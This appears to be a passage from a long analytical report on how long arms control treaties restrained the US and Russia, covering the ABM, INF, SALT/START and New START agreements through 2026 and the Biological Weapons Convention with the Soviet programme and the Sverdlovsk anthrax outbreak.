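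The Soviet Union may have chosen the unlawful site to save money, since former Soviet officials have said that a lawful one in the far north would have cost much more. The United States threatened in 1988 to declare a material breach but never did. The radar was not working, and the United States had no missile defence ready to deploy if both sides became free to build. In his CSBA study, Edelman counts the Soviet decision to correct this violation among the conditions for the arms control agreements reached at the end of the Cold War.

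The United States put more strain on the treaty. In March 1983 President Reagan announced what became the Strategic Defense Initiative, a research programme on missile defences, including weapons in space. The treaty allowed research, but Article V banned developing or testing space-based systems.

In October 1985 the administration announced a new reading of the treaty that would have removed most of this obstacle. Article II defined an ABM system as one "currently consisting of" interceptors, launchers and radars. Abraham Sofaer, the State Department's legal adviser, argued that the bans therefore covered only those 1972 technologies. A side agreement covered future systems based on "other physical principles", such as lasers, and required the parties only to discuss limits on them, as the Nuclear Threat Initiative summarizes it. Under this "broad interpretation", the United States could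 develop and test a laser in space but not deploy one.

Defenders of the traditional reading replied that the word "currently" showed the list was only an example. On their reading, Article V banned all space-based systems, and the side agreement was needed for new technology at the fixed land sites where the treaty permitted defences. Gerard Smith, who led the American negotiators, took this view. The traditional reading seems stronger, because a ban on space-based defences would have had little point if it left out the technologies most suited to space.

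The administration kept the broad reading as its legal position but said it would follow the narrower one in practice. Congress then refused to pay for tests that went beyond the narrower one, and the Clinton administration formally abandoned the broad reading in 1993. The dispute had also spread to other negotiations. At the 1986 Reykjavik summit, Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev came close to agreeing on deep nuclear cuts, but Gorbachev wanted to confine the American programme to the laboratory, and Reagan refused.

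These years give better evidence of restraint than the 1970s do, because an American president wanted the banned weapon and his opponents in Congress could cite the treaty as a legal reason to limit his tests. But his programme never produced a space-based system ready to deploy, so the government did not have to choose between keeping the treaty and deploying a working defence.

### From the Soviet collapse to the American notice

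The Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991, and some Republicans later argued that the treaty had ended with it. Documents from September 1997, listed by the Federation of American Scientists, were meant to settle the question. They named Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine as successors and distinguished the banned defences from permitted ones against shorter-range missiles. Clinton never sent them to the Senate, where the treaty's opponents hoped to defeat them.

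Meanwhile, the United States was starting to worry about missile attacks from different countries. In 1995 US intelligence agencies estimated that no new country would have a missile able to reach the American mainland for fifteen years. In July 1998 a commission led by Donald Rumsfeld, a former defense secretary, concluded that North Korea or Iran could have one within about five years of deciding to build it, and that the United States might not know when they had decided. The next month North Korea fired a three-stage rocket over Japan.

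The National Missile Defense Act, which Clinton signed in July 1999, made it US policy to defend the whole national territory against a limited missile attack as soon as the technology allowed. The Senate had approved its version by 97 votes to 3. Article I of the treaty forbade almost exactly this kind of defense, but the act did not order the president to withdraw.

Clinton tried to amend the treaty, and in January 2000 his government drafted a protocol that would have permitted a limited missile defence based in Alaska. Russia refused, partly because the radars for a small system could later support a large one. Two of the first three interception tests failed, and in September 2000 Clinton left the decision on deployment to his successor.

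George W. Bush wanted to be free of the limits altogether. In December 2001 he gave notice to Russia and, as Atomic Archive's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)* records, three other former Soviet republics. The notice invoked the supreme-interests clause and cited the spread of weapons of mass destruction and long-range missiles to other states, and the danger from terrorists. It did not accuse Russia of breaking the treaty.

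### Why the United States left

The threat from North Korea was real, but it explains why the United States wanted some missile defence better than it explains why it left the treaty. Clinton's proposed amendment would have addressed the same threat. Russia had refused it, but Bush's officials focused on persuading Russia to leave the treaty jointly. The threat also developed more slowly than many readers of the Rumsfeld report expected, and North Korea did not test a missile of intercontinental range until 2017.

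Technology had also improved. New sensors and guidance let an interceptor destroy a warhead by colliding with it, so it no longer needed a nuclear charge. By the day of the notice, the system had hit its target in three of five tests, all under conditions the testers had arranged in advance. Those results were promising, but nobody yet had a defence known to work. The treaty blocked the sea-based and other mobile tests the Pentagon wanted next.

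The consequences of leaving had probably changed more than either. In 1972 the Soviet Union would have responded to an American missile defense by adding many more warheads. In 2001 Russia was struggling to maintain the missiles it had, and Bush could expect it to protest but do little else.

Domestic politics best explains when the United States withdrew. Republicans had championed missile defence since Reagan, and Bush had campaigned on it. If he had lost the very close election of 2000, the treaty would probably have lasted a few more years, though the vote on the National Missile Defense Act of 1999 suggests that pressure for a national defence would have continued under any president.

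The treaty therefore lasted nearly thirty years partly because missile defences remained unattractive for so long. If engineers had learned to hit one warhead with another in 1980, the treaty might well have ended in the 1980s. When a banned technology improves faster, a party to the ban could come to want it much sooner.

### Missile defence after the treaty

After leaving the treaty, the United States built much less than its wish to escape the limits might suggest. Its national system became active in 2004 and has 44 interceptors in Alaska and California, according to the Atlantic Council's *Golden Dome needs a price tag and a clear objective to succeed*. The treaty had allowed 100 interceptors at a single site, but it would have banned this system because of its location and nationwide coverage. The system hit its target in twelve of about twenty tests between 1999 and the end of 2023,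 and it was not tested against a target of intercontinental range until 2017. In 2020 a ship-based interceptor also destroyed a target of that range, in a test that Article V of the treaty would have forbidden.

Until 2025 American policy relied on nuclear retaliation rather than interceptors to deter Russia and China. That January President Trump ordered a defence, which he later named Golden Dome, against all kinds of missile attack, including theirs. The plan has since become more modest. According to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026), the first stage, due in 2028, will link existing systems to protect against a smaller power or a surprise strike on national leaders. A second stage, due in 2035, would add newer technology such as directed-energy weapons.

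General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, estimates that it will cost $185 billion over ten years. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that a system that fully met Trump's order would cost $1.2 trillion over twenty years. Even that system could not fully counter a large Russian or Chinese attack, according to a finding by the office that the Atlantic Council quotes. Guetlein replied that the office's estimate was not for the system he is building.

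The part of Golden Dome that departs most from the ABM Treaty is a planned network of interceptors in orbit. Twelve companies had passed the first ground tests by August 2026. ExecutiveGov's *Space Force Plans 2027 Flight Demonstrations for Golden Dome's Orbital Interceptors* lists the remaining steps as flight tests from 2027, a 2029 attempt to destroy a missile in flight, and possible purchases from 2030.

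Congress may not pay for all of this. A Senate committee's draft budget for 2027 would give Golden Dome $9.4 billion of the $17.1 billion the administration had sought through a separate bill, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate Bill Gives Space Force $54.8B, Below $59.1B Request* (2026). The draft had not become law by mid-November. The programme's deputy director said that week that work was continuing on money already committed, according to DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026).

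More than twenty-four years after the treaty ended, neither former party has a defence that could stop the other's full arsenal. If the absence of such a defence was the restraint that mattered, it has outlasted the treaty, but if the ban on nationwide coverage was central, the restraint ended when the Alaskan interceptors went on alert in 2004.

### Whether the withdrawal did harm

Many opponents of the withdrawal predicted a new arms race, and for some years they looked wrong. Vladimir Putin called the decision a mistake but said it did not threaten Russia's security. In May 2002, before the notice period ended, he and Bush signed the Moscow Treaty, which limited each side to between 1,700 and 2,200 deployed strategic warheads. Edelman takes this as a sign that goodwill survived. According to the Congressional Research Service, however, Bush had intended to make the American cuts without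 a treaty and agreed to a formal text only because Russia insisted, which slightly weakens Edelman's argument.

The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation (2017), which favours the treaty, argues that limits on missile defences had made cuts in offensive missiles possible. Its best evidence is START II, which would have banned land-based missiles with multiple warheads. Russia's parliament had approved START II in 2000 on the understanding that the ABM Treaty would survive. On 14 June 2002, one day after the ABM Treaty ended, Russia declared that START II no longer bound it. START II had not entered into force in the nine years since it was signed, so it might have failed anyway. But Russia later built new missiles of the kind START II would have banned.

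Other effects appeared more slowly. Russia tried and failed to get a legal guarantee that American defences would not be aimed at its nuclear forces. In 2018 Putin presented several new nuclear weapons, among them a nuclear-powered cruise missile and an underwater drone, as an answer to those defences. That motive is believable because the weapons avoid the path that American interceptors cover, although the explanation also suited Putin politically and Russia had begun some of the work long before 2002. The withdrawal also set a precedent. Edelman recounts that when Russia's defence minister complained about the INF Treaty in 2005, Rumsfeld joked that Russia would have to leave the INF Treaty first, because the United States had already left the ABM Treaty.

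On balance, the withdrawal did little damage for about a decade, and some of the later deterioration has other causes, such as the wars in Iraq and Ukraine. But that first decade is a poor test of McNamara's argument, because Russia had little reason to react. Forty-four interceptors could not seriously weaken a force of roughly 1,500 deployed warheads.

Golden Dome may be a better test. Its supporters make much the same case as Bush did. The Atlantic Council's *Golden Dome is the missile defense the US needs* cites better technology and the growth of foreign arsenals, including China's 460 intercontinental missiles. By McNamara's reasoning, some of that growth could be a response to American defences.

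On the other side, the physicists Lamb and Grego (2026) argue in *Golden Dome Is Technologically and Financially Infeasible* that the shield cannot work at an acceptable price, and in a second article, *The Golden Dome Proposal is Destabilizing and Dangerous*, that it is also dangerous. Both claims can be true. A new missile takes a decade or more to develop, so planners in Moscow and Beijing have to prepare for the defence the United States might have by the late 2030s, even if they doubt it will ever work.

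## The INF Treaty and New START: breach, suspension and expiry, 1987–2026

The United States left the INF Treaty because Russia had secretly developed a missile that the treaty banned. It had left the ABM Treaty seventeen years earlier without accusing Russia of a breach. New START, the last limit on the two countries' long-range nuclear forces, expired in 2026 without either side giving notice of withdrawal. It was the latest in a series of agreements that began in 1972, and how long that restraint lasted depends heavily on whether one counts the agreements separately or together.

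### A ban on a whole class of missiles

In the late 1970s the Soviet Union began to deploy the SS-20, a mobile missile with three warheads that could reach all of Western Europe. In response, the United States began deploying Pershing II ballistic missiles and ground-launched cruise missiles, which fly low like small pilotless aircraft, in Europe in 1983. A Pershing II could reach the western Soviet Union in around ten minutes, leaving Soviet leaders very little time to decide whether a warning was real.

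The INF Treaty of 1987 banned the United States and the Soviet Union from possessing, producing or flight-testing ground-launched ballistic and cruise missiles, nuclear or conventional, with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. A total ban is easier to check than a cap because one missile is enough to prove a violation, so inspectors don't need to count the rest. The treaty did not cover missiles of the same range on ships, submarines and aircraft, which suited the United States because it had the stronger navy. Each side could also keep the nuclear charges and guidance systems from the missiles it destroyed.

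By June 1991 the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846, for a total of 2,692. Crews burned, crushed or blew up most of them. Unlike the ABM Treaty in its first decade, the INF Treaty eliminated weapons that both governments had paid for and deployed.

### Inspection until 2001

The earlier missile treaties relied on satellites, which can count silos and submarines but can easily miss a missile on a truck. The INF negotiators therefore added on-site inspections. The two governments exchanged lists of their missiles, launchers and sites, and inspectors visited the sites to check the lists. The inspectors then watched the weapons being destroyed and confirmed that the bases had closed. After that, each side could visit the listed sites at short notice, up to twenty times a year at first, then fifteen, and ten in the final years.

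Each side also kept inspectors at the gates of one missile factory on the other's territory. The Americans watched the plant at Votkinsk, in the Urals, which had assembled the SS-20. It was still assembling the SS-25, a permitted missile of longer range. The two missiles had similar first stages, so the inspectors measured large containers leaving the plant and could X-ray some of them to make sure no SS-20 was inside.

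These inspection rights lasted thirteen years and ended on 31 May 2001, as the treaty provided. The ban continued, but the parties again had only satellites and other intelligence to check it. Russia tested the 9M729 after inspections ended, but their end probably doesn't fully explain the breach. Inspectors could visit only listed sites, and their main task was to make sure that the old missiles were gone. Russia could have built and stored a new cruise missile somewhere else. More years of inspection would have made cheating riskier but still possible.

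### The 9M729

The 9M729 is a Russian cruise missile launched from a truck. According to American intelligence officials, Russia disguised its range by exploiting an exception in the treaty, which let a party test a missile meant for ships or aircraft at any range if it used a fixed launcher on land. Russia flew the 9M729 well beyond 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, then flew the same missile less than 500 kilometres from a mobile one. Either test could have been lawful alone, but together they gave Russia a mobile ground-launched missile of a forbidden range.

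The Obama administration raised its suspicions privately in 2013 and publicly found Russia in violation in July 2014. It did not name the missile, partly to protect its intelligence sources, which made the accusation easy to dismiss. Russia denied that any such missile existed. By early 2017 American officials were saying Russia had deployed it, and late that year they named it. Russia then acknowledged the 9M729 but said its range was only 480 kilometres. In January 2019 it showed journalists and foreign officers a launcher and a missile container. The United States did not attend, arguing that seeing the container would not reveal the missile's range.

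*Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) reports that images of debris have since confirmed the missile's use in Ukraine, which supports earlier reports of launches in 2022 and 2025. Debris alone does not prove range, but Ukrainian officials have described one flight of more than 1,200 kilometres. If they are right, Russia's stated range of 480 kilometres was false.

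Russia in turn accused the United States of using missiles of banned range as targets in missile-defence tests, and said that American armed drones met the treaty's definition of a cruise missile. The United States replied that the treaty permitted the target missiles and that a drone that returns to base is an aircraft. Russia's more serious charge was that the launchers at the missile-defence sites in Romania and Poland could fire Tomahawk cruise missiles, because they closely resembled the launchers American warships use for Tomahawks. The United States answered that the land version lacked the software and equipment to do so, but it never gave Russia a way to check.

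On 18 August 2019, sixteen days after the treaty ended, the United States fired a Tomahawk from a land-based launcher of this type. The test made Russia's worry seem more reasonable, but it did not show that the Romanian site had ever been able to fire one. In any case, a launcher that might be converted is a smaller problem than a banned missile already in service.

### From the finding to the withdrawal

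The United States stayed in the treaty for more than four years after publicly finding Russia in violation. Leaving would have freed Russia to deploy the missile openly while the United States had nothing comparable ready, and European allies wanted to keep the treaty. The Obama administration tried to persuade Russia to return to compliance. From late 2017 the Trump administration added sanctions and began research on an American missile, which the treaty allowed as long as the missile was not flight-tested.

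President Trump announced in October 2018 that the United States would withdraw from the INF Treaty. In December his secretary of state gave Russia sixty days to comply, and NATO backed the finding that Russia had violated the treaty. On 2 February 2019 the United States suspended its obligations and gave six months' notice of withdrawal. Russia suspended its obligations the same day, and the treaty ended in August.

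The INF Treaty's formal life of thirty-one years therefore overstates how long it restrained both parties. American officials dated Russia's first illegal tests to the late 2000s, which would give an effective life of about twenty years. If only deployment counts as a breach, the treaty was effective until about 2017. The United States stayed in the treaty long after the breach began, and left only when it had its own reasons to.

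### China as an outsider

China was one of those reasons. It never joined the treaty, and it built the kind of missile that the United States and Russia had given up. Admiral Harry Harris, then head of American forces in the Pacific, told Congress in 2017 that more than nine-tenths of China's land-based missiles would have broken the treaty if China had been a party. In 2007 the United States and Russia had jointly invited other countries to accept the ban. China had little reason to agree, because it would have had to destroy most of its missile force, while the other two would still have had their ships, aircraft and intercontinental missiles.

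China's role in the American exit is harder to judge. Trump cited China as well as Russia in October 2018, but the formal notice relied on Russia's violation alone. Messmer (2026), in *Avoiding a new nuclear arms race*, notes that some strategists had come to see both the ABM and INF treaties as too constraining. In April 2024 the Philippines became the first foreign country to host an American ground-launched system of the formerly banned range, which suggests that planners had Asia in mind. But the violation and NATO's support both concerned Europe, and the treaty had always allowed the United States to deploy missiles against China on ships and aircraft.

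Most likely, Russia's breach gave the United States the legal case for leaving, and China made the treaty less worth repairing. If Russia had destroyed its 9M729 missiles in 2018, the treaty would probably have survived for a while, though under growing pressure from American commanders in the Pacific.

In 2019 President Putin promised that Russia would not deploy missiles of this class in any region until the United States did. NATO dismissed the offer, saying Russia had already deployed the 9M729. In November 2024 Russia struck Ukraine with the Oreshnik, a new intermediate-range ballistic missile, and on 4 August 2025 its foreign ministry declared the moratorium over, citing American deployments in Europe and Asia. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda 2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), reports that the Oreshnik is now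 in Belarus too. Russia and the United States have both gone back to a class of weapon they had abolished, though on public evidence neither has fielded anything like the numbers it destroyed by 1991.

### The limits on long-range weapons

A separate series of agreements covered strategic offensive arms, the missiles and bombers that the United States and the Soviet Union (later Russia) could use to strike each other's homeland.

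| Agreement | In force | Central limits | Main omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I interim agreement | October 1972 – October 1977 | Missile launchers frozen at about 1,710 (US) and 2,350 (Soviet) | Bombers, number of warheads |
| SALT II | never | 2,400 missile launchers and bombers each, later 2,250 | Total number of warheads |
| START I | December 1994 – December 2009 | 1,600 missiles and bombers, 6,000 warheads | Warheads in storage |
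| SORT | June 2003 – February 2011 | 1,700 to 2,200 deployed warheads by the end of 2012 | Inspections, missiles and bombers |
| New START | February 2011 – February 2026 | 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers | Warheads in storage, short-range weapons |

The 1972 agreement from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) was a five-year stopgap. It let the Soviet Union keep more launchers because the United States had more bombers, which the agreement did not count, and was ahead in fitting several warheads to one missile. Both sides could still add warheads to the permitted missiles, and both added thousands. When the agreement expired in October 1977, each government announced it would keep to the limits while talks continued.

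SALT II, signed in June 1979, set equal totals for both sides and limited the number of missiles with several warheads. President Carter asked the Senate to put off its vote after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, and the treaty never entered into force. Ronald Reagan had campaigned against it, but as president he said he would do nothing to undercut it if the Soviet Union showed equal restraint. This arrangement lasted, despite American complaints of Soviet violations, until November 1986, when the United States deliberately exceeded one of the limits by equipping one more bomber with cruise missiles.

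START I, the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty, was the first of the series to require deep cuts, and it used the INF Treaty's inspection methods. It took more than three years to enter into force because the Soviet Union broke up five months after the signing, leaving strategic weapons in Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan as well as Russia. START II, which would have required further cuts, never took effect.

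The Strategic Offensive Reductions Treaty (SORT, or the Moscow Treaty), which Bush and Putin signed in 2002, was the loosest of the series. It did not define how to count warheads and provided for no inspections, so the two sides relied on those under START I. Its ceiling applied only on 31 December 2012, the day the treaty was due to expire. New START replaced it almost two years earlier, so the ceiling never took effect, although both countries were reducing their forces anyway.

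START I expired fourteen months before New START entered into force, and inspections stopped in between. But negotiators were already working on the new treaty, and the presidents signed it in April 2010. New START gave each side seven years to meet the treaty's limits, and both did so by the February 2018 deadline.

How much these agreements limited nuclear forces is debatable. The Congressional Research Service concludes in its treaty catalogue that the Cold War agreements rarely forced either side to change its planned forces much, and that they were more valuable as a channel of communication. This fits the SALT years well but the 1990s less so, because START I required the destruction of missiles and bombers under inspection. Even then, the end of the Cold War would have led to some of those cuts without a treaty.

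### How New START ended

Inspections under New START stopped in 2020, six years before the treaty expired, because of the Covid-19 pandemic, and they never resumed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends*. In early 2021 the Biden administration and Russia agreed to the only extension the treaty allowed, for the maximum of five years. In 2022, the year it invaded Ukraine, Russia refused to let American inspectors return.

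In February 2023 Putin suspended Russia's participation in New START. He said Russia could not admit American inspectors to its nuclear sites while the United States and NATO sought its defeat in Ukraine. Russia stopped sharing data and attending consultative meetings but promised to respect the numerical limits. The State Department called the suspension "legally invalid", because the treaty had no provision for suspension, and soon withheld its own twice-yearly data. According to the Congressional Research Service, both governments kept notifying each other of missile launches under a separate 1988 agreement.

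The last data, for 1 September 2022, showed Russia with 1,549 warheads, one below the limit. The United States had 1,419 warheads on 662 missiles and bombers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. After that, each side had to estimate the other's forces. The State Department concluded that Russia did not go far above the limits in 2024 but may have slightly exceeded the warhead limit for part of the year. The evidence that Russia broke the inspection and data rules was therefore much stronger than the evidence that it exceeded the caps.

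In September 2025, Putin offered to keep to the central limits for one year after the treaty expired if the United States did the same. This would have been a political pledge with no legal force and no verification. Trump told a reporter that the proposal "sounds like a good idea to me" (Federation of American Scientists, *The Aftermath*), but his government did not take it up.

Messmer thinks Putin made the offer mainly to avoid the cost of an arms race while he was fighting in Ukraine. She points out that Russia was developing strategic weapons outside the treaty's limits and did not offer to restrain them. In *No Extension of the New START Treaty?*, Schneider (2026), a former Pentagon official who defends Trump's decision, objects that Russia had been violating the treaty for years and was now proposing limits that nobody could check. Those are good reasons to distrust the offer, but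 refusing it did not restore inspections. Accepting it would have kept both sides publicly committed to the limits for a year, and either could have withdrawn if it found evidence of a build-up.

The day before New START expired on 5 February 2026, Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that real arms control was impossible without China. China refused to join, saying its forces were far smaller, and Russia answered that any wider treaty should also cover France and Britain. In a post quoted in Fox News' *The world’s top nuclear powers have no arsenal limits*, Trump called New START badly negotiated and "grossly violated" and proposed "a new, improved and modernized Treaty". No such treaty was under negotiation when New START expired.

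Because New START had a fixed term, its limits would end unless both governments acted to keep them. Trump had invoked a withdrawal clause to leave the INF Treaty, but he could let New START expire without taking any action.

### Talks and forces in late 2026

Two days after New START expired, the arms control podcast *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentioned reports of an informal understanding to do nothing drastic for six months. Neither government is known to have confirmed it. Russia said it would keep to the central limits as long as the United States did, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russia's Nuclear Weapons*. A senior American official then rejected maintaining the limits and called New START a "bad deal".

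Diplomacy since then has not produced any limits. On 1 October 2026 Putin said Russia was ready to return to talks on strategic arms. Later that month his deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said there was no bilateral dialogue with the United States, only occasional meetings at international events (Vedomosti, *Рябков*, 2026).

On 19 November Xi Jinping, Putin and Trump met in Shenzhen, the first summit of the three countries' leaders. The last of the four points in their joint text, Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), promises a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons, but sets no limits or timetable. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) finds one small sign of movement: Xi did not repeat China's usual position that the other two must make deep cuts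 before it will negotiate. Trump said that China would want the United States to give up 2,000 weapons in exchange for a halt to China's build-up, and that this would be hard for him to do. The next day Ryabkov said he saw no grounds yet for early three-way talks on disarmament, according to RT's *Рябков* (2026).

Nuclear forces have changed less than the legal limits on them. SIPRI estimates that in January 2026, the month before New START expired, Russia had 1,796 deployed warheads and the United States about 1,770. Both figures exceed the treaty's limit of 1,550, but the treaty counted each bomber as one warhead, while SIPRI counts the weapons stored at bomber bases. The American figure also includes about 100 short-range bombs in Europe that the treaty did not cover, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *United States nuclear weapons, 2026* (2026). Excluding those bombs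 and the bomber weapons leaves about 1,370 American warheads on long-range missiles.

For Russia, Kristensen, Korda and colleagues estimate 892 warheads on land-based missiles and 704 on submarines. The total of 1,596 is 46 over the old cap, before counting any bombers. They nevertheless judge that Russia appears to have stayed within the limits. They made the estimate without treaty data, so it cannot establish a difference this small.

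Kristensen and Korda, who produced the latest figures, attribute the worldwide rise in deployed warheads mainly to a reassessment of Russian deployments, along with new Chinese and Indian deployments. Some of the rise may therefore reflect better information about warheads that already existed. Some press coverage has nevertheless treated the figures as the start of a build-up. LB.ua's *РФ і Китай нарощують ядерні арсенали* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, described Russia's total as its highest since 2017 and its fourth yearly increase in a row.

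Russia has warheads in storage and missiles with room for more of them, and Kristensen and colleagues estimate that it could raise its deployed total by up to 60 percent. Bombers would take hours or days to arm, submarines months and land-based missiles several years. New missiles would take longer still. Russia's Sarmat missile is more than eight years behind schedule, and its American counterpart, the Sentinel, is at least four years late and about 81 percent over its original cost estimate.

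So the United States and Russia seem to have kept roughly to the main limits for some months after the treaty expired. This is only weak evidence that they still want restraint, because any large increase would take time and would now be harder for outsiders to see. Putin has said that he will decide in 2027 whether to keep observing the limits. SIPRI estimates that China's stockpile grew from about 600 warheads to 620 during 2025, and that China already has more launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles than either Russia or the United States.

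### Five agreements or one regime

No treaty limiting long-range offensive weapons was in force between October 1977 and December 1994. Washington and Moscow largely kept to the SALT limits anyway for the first nine of those years, but for the last eight they did not have even an informal ceiling, although they signed START I midway through those eight years. Many accounts therefore overstated the record when they described New START's expiry as the end of more than fifty years of limits. The Los Angeles Times wrote that the two largest arsenals had no caps for the first time in over half a century, and Messmer makes a similar claim about strategic weapons.

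The lifespan of this restraint therefore varies enormously with the method of counting.

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Each agreement separately | 5, 0, 15, about 8 and 15 years |
| Years with a treaty in force | about 36, in stretches of 5 and 31 |
| Years with a treaty in force or limits observed without one | about 45, in stretches of 14 and 31 |
| From the first agreement to the end of the last | about 53 |

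Even the number of agreements depends on which ones are counted. Knox (2026), in *Nuclear Weapons Without Limits*, counts New START as the eighth strategic agreement since 1972, while the table above lists five. Adding START II, the ABM Treaty and the INF Treaty would make eight, though two of the eight never entered into force.

The individual agreements were short-lived partly because negotiators chose short terms. They gave the SALT I agreement five years because they expected to replace it, so its expiry on schedule is little evidence that either side wanted to be free of limits. START I also ended quite differently from New START, because in 2009 both presidents wanted a successor and had one in force within fourteen months.

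Treating the whole series as one regime corrects for that, but it wrongly counts 1975, when both sides were adding warheads as fast as they liked, the same as 2005, when inspectors were visiting missile bases. It also treats the eight years after 1986 as a minor interruption, though nobody could have known at the time that they would be one. If the Soviet Union had not changed course under Gorbachev, historians might now say that strategic arms control failed after fourteen years.

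For someone deciding how far to rely on a limit, the thirty-one years spanned by START I and New START seem the fairest single figure. A treaty was in force throughout, and each main agreement had real limits and inspections, despite the fourteen months without inspectors and the slow decay after 2020. The figure is provisional, because if the United States and Russia sign a new treaty in a few years, the period since February 2026 may come to look like another gap in a longer regime.

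## The Biological Weapons Convention: in force since 1975, secretly violated

Unlike the US–Russian nuclear agreements, the Biological Weapons Convention has been in force without a break since it took effect on 26 March 1975, and no state has ever withdrawn from it. But the Soviet Union, one of the treaty's three official keepers, was already violating it when it took effect and continued to do so for about seventeen years.

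### What the convention bans

Under Article I, each party promises never to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire biological agents or toxins (poisons made by living things) in types or quantities that have no peaceful or protective justification. Because the ban is based on purpose rather than a list of forbidden organisms, it also covers anything that biologists create later. But the same laboratory work can lead to a vaccine or a weapon, so whether a state is complying often depends on what its government intends.

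Parties must also destroy any existing weapons or convert them to peaceful use, pass the national measures the ban requires, and not help anyone else acquire such weapons. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 had already banned the use of germ weapons in war, but it did not stop states from making them, and many governments had reserved the right to retaliate in kind. *Biological Weapons Convention*, by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), counts 189 parties and describes the convention as the first multilateral treaty to ban an entire category of weapons of mass destruction.

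The United States gave up biological weapons before the treaty negotiations ended. On 25 November 1969, President Nixon announced that it would never use them, would destroy its stocks and would confine its research to defence. A six-month government-wide review had concluded that the weapons offered no compelling military advantage. According to his speechwriter William Safire, Nixon also reasoned that he didn't need them as a deterrent because he would answer a germ attack with nuclear weapons.

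The weapons may have been useful. In *Biological warfare*, a review in Issues in Science and Technology of a history of the American programme, Jonathan Tucker points out that secret US field trials had shown that germ weapons could kill on a very large scale. He suggests that American planners feared poorer countries would adopt them as a cheap substitute for nuclear weapons, and that Nixon was sending those countries a misleading message that the weapons weren't worth the effort. Tucker also mentions criticism of the United States for using herbicides in Vietnam, and both motives could have played a part. A nuclear power loses little by giving up a weapon that mainly helps states without nuclear weapons.

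### Why there are no inspections

Britain started the negotiations in 1968 by proposing to deal with biological weapons separately from chemical ones, which armies had used widely and valued more. Its 1969 draft called for the UN Secretary-General to investigate complaints that a state had used biological weapons. Until March 1971, the Soviet Union insisted on a single treaty covering both kinds of weapon. That August, the Soviet Union and the United States submitted identical drafts that left out the investigations Britain had proposed.

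The final text requires parties to consult one another about problems and lets them complain to the UN Security Council, which may investigate. Any of the council's five permanent members, including the United States and the Soviet Union (now Russia), can veto an investigation.

Soviet governments had resisted foreign inspectors on their territory throughout the Cold War, so demanding inspections would probably have prevented a treaty. Western officials also doubted that inspections would work, since a weapons laboratory and a vaccine laboratory can look much alike. The United States had already given up its biological weapons without asking for anything in return, so American officials saw even an unverified Soviet promise as a gain. They reasoned that a broken promise would matter little if the weapons had no military value, but Soviet leaders valued them far more than the Americans did.

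### The Soviet programme

The Soviet Union had worked on biological weapons since the 1920s, and it greatly expanded the work after signing the convention in April 1972. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist and vice-president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, had urged the leadership to apply the new methods of genetics to weapons. In 1973 and 1974 the government set up an organization later known as Biopreparat, which presented itself as a civilian developer of medicines and vaccines, but military officers held many of its senior posts. The defence ministry kept its own, older institutes, and the ministries of health and agriculture ran other parts of the programme.

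Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, who published the fullest history of the Soviet biological weapons programme in 2012, describe it as the largest that any country has run. Estimates of its peak workforce, in the 1980s, reach about 60,000 people at several dozen sites. These figures are rough because many staff did ordinary civilian work or did not know what their research was for.

Former insiders, including Ken Alibek, who became Biopreparat's second-in-command, have said they never believed that the United States had given up its biological weapons. Raymond Garthoff, a former American diplomat, has suggested that US intelligence added to this distrust by using double agents to feed Moscow false reports of a continuing American programme, though the effect of those reports is uncertain. The convention gave the Soviet government no way to check whether the Americans had stopped. Inspections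 might have reassured it as well as exposing its violations.

### The deaths at Sverdlovsk

In April and May 1979 at least 66 people died of anthrax in Sverdlovsk, a city in the Urals now called Yekaterinburg. American officials suspected a leak from a military laboratory there and raised the matter in March 1980, during the convention's first review conference. The Soviet government blamed infected meat. The United States never took the case to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

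Western scientists disagreed about the cause for more than a decade. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had encouraged Nixon's renunciation, heard the Soviet account from doctors involved and thought it plausible. In 1992, after the Soviet Union had dissolved, Russia let him bring a team to the city to test it.

The secret police had taken the hospital records, so the team worked from an official list of the dead, gravestones and interviews with families. They mapped where the victims had been in the daytime in early April. Most had lived or worked in a narrow strip running south from the military site to the edge of the city. Farther south, animals had died in villages along the same line. Weather records showed that the wind had blown in that direction on 2 April, shortly before the first people fell ill. Infected meat would have caused cases wherever people bought it, rather than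 along the path of the wind.

Two local pathologists, Faina Abramova and Lev Grinberg, supplied separate evidence from autopsy tissue samples they had hidden for years. In 1993 they and two colleagues reported damage in the samples that pointed to inhaled anthrax. Meselson's team published its map in *Science* in 1994 and concluded that the laboratory had accidentally released the anthrax into the air.

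This settled where the outbreak came from but did not by itself prove a violation, because the convention lets a state keep dangerous organisms for protective research. Proof that the Soviet Union had been making weapons came from people who had worked on them.

### The defectors and Yeltsin's admission

Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in October 1989. He described a programme much larger than Western intelligence had believed. The British and American governments kept his account secret and pressed Mikhail Gorbachev in private, partly because they didn't want a public quarrel to weaken him or upset other arms control negotiations.

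Gorbachev denied the programme but let British and American experts visit four Biopreparat sites in January 1991. Their hosts kept them out of some areas and gave evasive answers, yet the visitors left convinced that the work was offensive. Alibek emigrated to the United States in 1992 and gave an even broader account.

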